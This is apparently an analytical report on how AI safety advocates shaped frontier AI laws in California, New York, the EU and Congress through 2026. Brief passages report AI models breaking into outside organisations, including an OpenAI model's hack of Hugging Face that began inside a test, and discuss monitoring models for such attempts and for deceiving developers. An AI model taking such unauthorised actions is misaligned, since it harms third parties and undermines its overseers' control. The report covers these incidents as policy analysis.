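The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Google and Meta objected in letters to Wiener, and OpenAI argued that AI regulation was a federal matter and that the bill would create legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

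Some opponents of California's SB 1047 did not develop AI models themselves. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged late improvements to the bill but still saw substantial problems with its design. Business groups also opposed it. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts.

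Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Anthropic (2024) later wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic placed the new version about halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for.

The biggest change was to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state body that would have issued guidance to developers. The amendments also narrowed the state's power to punish a company before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices well enough to prescribe them, and that companies would find better ones if they were liable for disasters.

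The argument is reasonable, but acting on it removed the powers most likely to slow development. Liability makes a company more careful only if the company thinks a disaster is likely and expects to still exist to pay the damages. A regulator that acts before a disaster can stop a company that wrongly believes one is unlikely. The letter is also good evidence that the amended bill would not have slowed AI much, because Anthropic expected the burden to be manageable and said its worries about innovation had greatly diminished.

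### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house, and the bill had fallen six votes short of that in the Assembly.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

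Newsom's complaint about size can't have been decisive, because a year later he signed a law that used the same computing threshold and applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new law did not ban dangerous releases or impose large penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections, which fits these omissions.

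Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters for the strength of the opposition. It thought they had paid too little attention, until very late, to burdens that did nothing to prevent catastrophes. The bill might have passed with fewer such burdens, but OpenAI objected to any state law of this kind, so redrafting would not have resolved its objection.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of frontier AI policy. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Safety researchers had a smaller role this time, as reviewers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, lists Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI among those who commented on the draft.

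The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. In July 2025 Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, along these lines, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Encode was again a sponsor, joined by the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group. Anthropic endorsed the bill but still preferred a federal law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

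California's SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and publish a summary of its risk assessment with each new model. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The American order of June 2026 neglected internal use. SB 53 covers it, but only by requiring the company to report its own view of the risk.

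### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in the summer of 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a court could order a company to comply. The bill also covered some models trained on a frontier model's answers, the method Chinese companies use to catch up cheaply.

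Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December on condition that the legislature change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the industry had also pressed for changes. The final version (New York State Senate, 2026) omits the ban, the court orders and the clause on copied models, and takes most of its wording from California's law.

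New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final law kept several other provisions from the legislature's version. A new state office will have the power to write further reporting rules.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
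|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100M to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers covered | All | Main duties only above $500M in revenue | Main duties only above $500M in revenue |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, tests, shutdown capability, yearly audit | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries | As SB 53, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
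| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1M per violation | $1M, then $3M |
| Can it delay training? | Yes, until protections are in place or by court order | No | Only until the developer files its statement |
| Can it delay release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Only until the developer publishes its report | Only until the developer publishes its report and files its statement |

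New York bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the developer only has to name its owners, offices and contacts and pay a share of the state oversight office's costs. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Both laws indirectly discourage companies from releasing dangerous models by requiring them to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises to hold back a dangerous model and then releases it, the state can fine it. The fine is small, though. California's maximum, $1 million, is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. A company can also change its promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

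### What came out of the American bills

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Legislators weakened SB 53 further after industry lobbying, which Winshell (2025) described in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

The final law has no equivalent to SB 1047's yearly audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without them, the state has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they have promised. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, suspicion and tips from employees.

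Whistleblower protections also narrowed between SB 1047 and SB 53. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the change to late amendments. SB 1047 would have protected contractors, unpaid advisers and company officers who reported a danger, while SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trains a model and notices something alarming may not qualify, though older state law still protects anyone who reports a violation.

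Governors and companies therefore removed nearly all of the safety groups' proposals for stopping a company but kept most of their proposals for informing the public. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. The spread of these laws helps explain why companies and the White House have pushed for the federal government to override them.

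### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use. A system that sorted job applications would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they can do both tasks and many others. That summer, the Future of Life Institute asked for changes so that the law would regulate general-purpose systems directly, rather than only after someone put them to a risky use.

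National governments added such systems to their drafts over the following year, before ChatGPT existed. This timing is better evidence of the institute's influence than anything in the history of the pause letter, because there was not yet any public alarm to explain the change. However, academics and some members of the European Parliament had also noticed the same gap.

TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on customers who used a model for risky purposes. The most serious challenge to binding rules for these models came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct without immediate penalties. France had Mistral to protect and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and a former French digital minister was advising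 Mistral.

The negotiators compromised in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and give technical information to companies that build on the model. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

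These duties took effect in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote it. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. Neither American law requires such a promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a violation.

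Like American licensing of releases, these powers do not stop a company from training and doing research elsewhere. The threat is still considerable because Europe has hundreds of millions of potential customers, and a company may fix a problem to avoid losing them. The fix would slow AI development only if it took people or computing power away from the next model.

### What companies have done differently

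Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute found that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Companies were publishing frontier AI safety policies before the laws required it. The first appeared in September 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had done so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concludes that much of SB 53 legally requires what the major companies already claimed to do. The laws matter most for companies that had published little and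 for any that might otherwise stop publishing.

SB 53 can also make companies promise less, because they risk a fine for every commitment they break. Their lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the commitments few and vague. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its own scaling policy as a separate document. Mowshowitz took this as proof that the company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. He doubted that any required risk report could stop a company that wanted to game the exercise.

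A company may have two documents in good faith, because it may want to experiment with ambitious rules that it would not dare to make legally binding. But having two documents limits what the law can do about the pace of AI development, because any promise to slow down is likely to be in the one that the state can't enforce.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through third parties' security. One of OpenAI's own models had done this when it hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

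SB 53 handles such cases badly. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody could fall outside both definitions. OpenAI's proposal would close part of this gap, and it would help the company if California's law became the national model. Monitoring would slow training only if someone had to stop training when the monitor raised an alarm.

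Release dates are harder to connect to these laws. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it decided not to offer EU users a new model that could handle images, but it objected mainly to privacy law, and it released the model elsewhere. A company could also quietly delay a launch by a few days to finish a risk report, so a small effect would be easy to miss. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53.

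SB 53 may matter more for what officials learn from it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, including rules on AI that automates AI research. The careers of people who worked on the report show how closely connected the field is. Since then, one contributor has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, two have joined Coefficient Giving, and one has joined Anthropic, while an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

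### The four questions

Safety advocates persuaded California's legislature to pass the bill they wanted, but the governor vetoed it. They then won weaker laws in California and New York. In the EU, they won binding rules on general-purpose AI models despite opposition from the bloc's three largest economies.

SB 1047 would almost certainly not have existed without effective altruists, and SB 53 grew out of its failure. California would probably have passed some law on AI companies anyway, but it might have addressed deepfakes and discrimination instead of catastrophic risks. European politicians would very likely have added rules on general-purpose models once ChatGPT appeared. But without two years of earlier work, the French, German and Italian proposal would have been more likely to succeed.

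The laws have probably had no measurable effect on the speed of development so far, since companies can write their reports while they train models and no official in California or New York can order them to stop training. SB 1047 might have delayed a few releases by weeks or months, and perhaps some internal research, if an attorney general had been willing to sue a leading company. The state would first have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable, and the company would have known far more about the model than the state did.

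If these laws affect the pace of AI development at all, they slow it. The reports are unlikely to help rivals catch up, because California and New York both let companies remove trade secrets from them. The European Commission is the most likely to cause a noticeable delay, because its fines are large enough to matter and it can keep a model off the market.

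## Congress, election money and the White House campaign against effective altruism, 2025–2026

Congress could override the California and New York laws by passing a federal law, which is called preemption. The largest AI companies would rather follow one national set of rules than fifty state sets. Safety advocates have mostly opposed preemption, fearing that Congress would remove the state laws without replacing them with anything as strong.

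### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats and needed only a simple majority, so they could lose three votes and still keep the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed to a five-year version that spared some laws protecting children and musicians. She then changed her mind and moved to delete the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

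The lopsided vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Once a few Republicans had defected, the ban was lost, and even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to delete it. The early defectors mattered most, and they had heard from many people besides safety advocates. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to the ban, and child-safety groups had campaigned against it. Blackburn talked about children and artists, not catastrophe. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, called the alliance "almost impossibly broad", able to include both Democratic convention-goers and the editors of Breitbart. Safety groups belonged to it but probably did not win the deciding votes.

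President Trump then tried to bypass Congress by signing an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Representative Ted Lieu's office pointed out the next day that a president cannot repeal a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later in December.

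In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had looked for months for a Democrat to join him. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Their terms changed quickly:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
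|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year ban on enforcing most of them |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | No state rules on AI development for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act (revised outline) | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act (draft) and MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws survive |

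The June draft would have made large developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits twice a year. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called it a bill for visibility, because nothing in it would have stopped a company from deploying a model that failed an audit. Leicht thought the draft would improve safety, but the main safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Trahan. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht objected that such attacks teach politicians not to offer compromises.

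The groups bet that waiting would get them a better deal, and it did. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the July bill had narrower preemption and gave the government an emergency power. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a supporter of the bill, credited researchers and civil society advocates with helping to improve it. That credit is weak evidence of influence, because politicians often thank the people they have consulted, but the change also came within weeks of the campaign and matched its main demand.

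Safety groups still had many allies. On 16 September ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signers included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The November revision is weaker evidence of the groups' influence than the July revision because it came after an election that strengthened the Democrats.

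### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Public First launched some months later to oppose it. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* give their donors and results:

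| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25M each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, $25M | Anthropic, $40M to a linked nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1M |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54M | Over $63M |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Public First therefore spent more than its rival, Leading the Future, although the latter had announced commitments of $140 million. The win rates are a poor guide to influence because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

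Other totals differ because they measure different things. The writer Molly White's tracker found $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, while the networks' own totals may also include state races. Money transferred between committees can also be counted twice, once when it is transferred and again when the recipient spends it. Leading the Future's main committee had paid $47 million to other committees by mid-October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) totaled more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors, including money that the groups had not spent.

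Anthropic stipulated that its $40 million gift to Public First could not be spent on elections. The condition limits election spending less than it appears to, because the gift can pay for Public First's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group on the same side, spent more than $1 million against two candidates who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

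Relying on Anthropic is a problem for safety advocates because the company's goals sometimes differ from theirs. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it even harder to stop a dangerous release. Any total that counts Public First's spending as the movement's own includes money from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in selling shares and beating its rivals.

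### Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which punishes a few opponents in the hope of frightening the rest. Bores lost, but nobody can tell how much the group's advertisements contributed. Voters had other reasons to prefer Lasher, and Bores's side had almost twice as much money. The race is therefore poor evidence that safety advocates can buy a seat in Congress, and only weak evidence that the industry can.

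Punishing Bores also cost the network donations. OpenAI's staff protested so strongly after the race that Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again. By November the network had just over $20 million left.

Other legislators who wrote AI laws won their races. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham, but she lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, but he came out for state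 AI regulation after he was elected governor of Florida.

### Newly rich employees

The sums spent on the 2026 elections may soon look small. Leicht warned that staff at AI companies are about to become very rich as their employers sell shares to the public, and that many of them will want to change American AI policy. They can't use the shares they have pledged to charity for election campaigns, since US charities may not campaign for candidates, but they will have other money. Spending $60 million together would roughly match Public First's total spending in the midterms.

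Leicht worries that donors have few options, because Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups and he thinks they have mostly committed to the same tactics. Donors who distrust these groups may give nothing, while those who give heavily may provoke a backlash and put candidates off discussing AI at all. He would rather donors built a variety of organisations that can reach both parties and work with politicians who disagree with the current coalition. He admits to some bias, since he liked the June draft that the coalition opposed.

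The Bores race strengthens his argument, since the side with the most visible money lost and the winning side's donors then fell out. His argument is weaker on tactics, because the coalition held out for a better federal bill and by December had three better ones to choose from, though none has passed.

### What voters wanted

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues reported. High prices, the war in Iran and worries about corruption were the main reasons voters turned away from the Republicans, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. 80,000 Hours, which has an incentive to stress AI's importance, ranked AI only fourth or fifth among the reasons for the Republicans' defeat.

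Voters were nevertheless hostile to AI and to the pace of its development. The results below come from a September poll in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), a Politico poll cited in Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), NBC's exit poll, and surveys that 80,000 Hours quotes without naming the pollster.

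| Poll | View, as reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | AI has been developing "too fast" | 64% |
| Quoted by 80,000 Hours | AI is advancing too quickly | 67% |
| Quoted by 80,000 Hours | AI is advancing too slowly | 2% |
| Quoted by 80,000 Hours | Government should keep AI safety rules even if they slow development | 80% |
| Politico, September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
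| NBC exit poll | AI will harm society more than it helps | About 67% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choice of candidate | Over 50% |

Someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. The question about keeping safety rules is more useful because it mentions a drawback, but none of these questions asked whether people would accept a particular delay, or a smaller lead over China, in return for safety. The exit poll and 80,000 Hours differ on how much AI affected votes. People who say an issue mattered a lot to their vote may have chosen the same party without it.

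On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the data centres in 40 of them. These votes could affect the pace of AI development more directly than most AI laws, because companies need data centres to train models. But a developer turned away by one town can usually go to another, so the effect will be small unless whole states follow. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for a pause on new data centre projects until the state has stronger regulations, according to Mint's *US midterm election results*.

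Effective altruists did little to create this public mood. Residents who oppose a data centre usually complain about electricity bills, water and pollution, whereas Coefficient Giving's large grants have gone to research and measurement. People would also have feared job losses without effective altruists. The movement can more plausibly take credit for the narrower worry about extinction, which the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff mentioned in his victory speech. But 80,000 Hours attributes the change in Congress mostly to two events of 2026: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was not the work of safety advocates, and the resignation from Anthropic of Jacob Coxon, a safety advocate.

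Advocates had more influence over politicians than over voters. Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that companies and workers in his state had been telling him about an existential threat for years. When the hacks alarmed his colleagues, he already knew the argument and had proposals to offer.

### The White House campaign

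In mid-September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of AI taking over a hoax. Scribner (2026) collected these statements in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, along with a charge by Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks. Sacks said that organisations linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for rules which would handicap the United States.

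The memo that circulated in the White House the following week went further. Its author advises Trump on politics but does not work for the White House, so the memo is evidence of what people around the president wanted him to think, not of government policy. According to Curi and Caputo, the author wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", a reference to effective altruists who study whether shrimp can suffer. The author also raised abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without tying any of them to Dario Amodei. He or she called the Amodei family's links to the movement "the Anthropic knot".

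Sacks was right that the movement's donors pay for a large network of researchers and advisers, some of whom have promoted strict rules, but he was wrong if he meant that the demand for regulation comes from that network. ARI's 19 co-signers included groups focused mainly on children, consumers or the family, and 64% of Americans also want regulation. Whether tougher rules would handicap the United States depends on its lead over China, which is several months by most measures.

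The movement responded mildly to the scrutiny, which included the New York Post calling it a "wacky cult". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Khaleej Times that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith, and that the movement could explain them better. He saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people were now curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, but conceded that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

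### Whether the attacks are a sign of influence

People rarely campaign against a group they consider harmless, so the attacks are some evidence that effective altruists matter. But they are better evidence that the movement was a convenient target, and they show little about who has changed any decision. The midterms were seven weeks away, and most voters thought AI was developing too fast. It was easier for the administration to mock a small group with unusual views about shrimp than to argue with most of the electorate. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies picked Amodei as a target partly because of his politics, and a senior official called him "a little too weird" for the president.

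Forlini suggested that the campaign might give the movement its biggest platform yet, and noted that public fear of AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. That fear was already growing beforehand, so the attacks may not have contributed to the increase.

The attacks could still do damage among Republicans, whose votes any AI law needs. A Republican who agrees with safety advocates now risks being associated with a group that the president's allies call un-American, and a congressional office may hesitate to take on a fellow whose salary comes from the movement's donors. The worst of this has not happened so far. In November Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, put her name to the strictest of the main bills. Public First had supported Maloy's campaign, but she had introduced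 a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks before that, so she probably received the money because of her views.

### The bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broad bills on frontier AI that were before Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Other members of Congress have proposed narrower or more drastic measures.

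| Bill | Main sponsors | Main power | Could it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Audits and disclosure; blocking dangerous models | Little |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Government approval before release | Little, if companies can still train and use models internally |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Binding standards; evaluators inside companies; limits on capability growth | Yes |
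| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Orders to slow or shut down a system after an incident | Only in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; temporary pause on advanced AI | Yes, more than any other |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three broad bills aimed at the pace of AI development. It would let CAISI, the federal testing office, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs it uses. CAISI could also require a minimum of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the company would test models before internal use and before release, so the company could not avoid the rules by not releasing a model.

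If CAISI barred the time horizon of a company's best model from doubling faster than every six months, the horizon could grow at most fourfold in a year, compared with about tenfold at the late-2026 rate. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because the company would not know exactly how capable a model was until it had trained it, and the tests are imprecise. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but would not cover gains from better algorithms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, because the framework's most important requirements relied on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

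Hashim and colleagues noted that timing is the bill's biggest problem. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, and the first models the rules cover will have 32 times the horizon of those on sale when the bill passes. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the emergency power as targeted at serious and immediate danger, so it would not justify a general slowdown before the other measures take effect.

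Lieu's bill would penalize companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to pause AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. No Republican senator has publicly endorsed the bill, and the Democratic leaders have not adopted it. A new group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign for a halt, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s and costing at least $1 million.

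Safety advocates' influence is easiest to trace in a smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides's office presents as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. Under the bill, CAISI would only collect information, tracking how far AI systems can develop their successors.

### The veto

Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. The bills will then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If all 56 Democrats agree, four Republican votes will be needed, which seems possible, since Blackburn, Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have already pressed for action on AI.

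Trump opposes binding rules and has vowed to veto the Democrats' legislation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with no defections, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Leading the Future has supported dozens of the new members, and the veto could stand if even a few of them in either chamber are reluctant to override it.

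80,000 Hours suggests several ways round a veto. Congress can attach measures, including proper funding for CAISI, to bills that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, which congressional leaders are already using for chip controls. Senators can also question companies under oath and hold up appointments. One idea with support in both parties would directly affect the pace of development by forbidding companies to train more powerful models until they had secured their existing ones against theft by China. A company with poor security might then have to stop training for months, and Republicans could vote for the delay as a measure against a foreign rival.

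80,000 Hours doubts that these routes would slow AI enough, and expects a stronger law to pass only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, safety advocates' main task until then is to prepare a good bill.

### Policy without a slowdown, so far

Safety advocates got the decision they wanted on preemption three times, in the 2025 Senate vote and in both revisions of the FRONTIER Act. They helped elect Wiener and Rutinel but failed to elect Bores, and they still have no federal law.

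The Senate would probably have deleted the ban in 2025 without effective altruists, because governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups had their own reasons to oppose it. The Democratic victory would also have happened without them. They are more likely to have made a difference to the July 2026 revision. Without their years of drafting and briefing, the December bills would probably deal less with catastrophic risk and might not mention the growth of AI capabilities at all.

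None of this has yet changed the speed of AI development. The state laws that advocates saved from preemption do not slow training. Local votes on data centres might, but they were mostly other people's work. If Congress passes the SAFE AI Act and CAISI uses its powers, AI development will slow by an amount that depends on limits nobody has set. A weaker law that Trump will sign is more likely before 2029, and companies could comply with most versions of it without delaying training of their next models.

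## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal in 2026

Companies that train frontier models can slow down without legislation from Congress. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Safety researchers outside the company had proposed this kind of rule, and other developers adopted versions of it. Anthropic never paused because of the promise, and withdrew it in February 2026.

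### How a scaling policy works

A scaling policy is a company's published rule that ties further development or release to safeguards. Its authors could not know in 2023 when a dangerous ability would appear, so they wrote conditional promises:

1. The company lists dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each. One of Anthropic's is the ability to give significant help to people with an undergraduate science degree who want to make a biological weapon.
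2. It tests its models at intervals. From October 2024 Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements.
3. If a model has passed a threshold, or if the company cannot rule that out, it adds stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back and stops training stronger ones until they are.

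Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was for the next level of danger.

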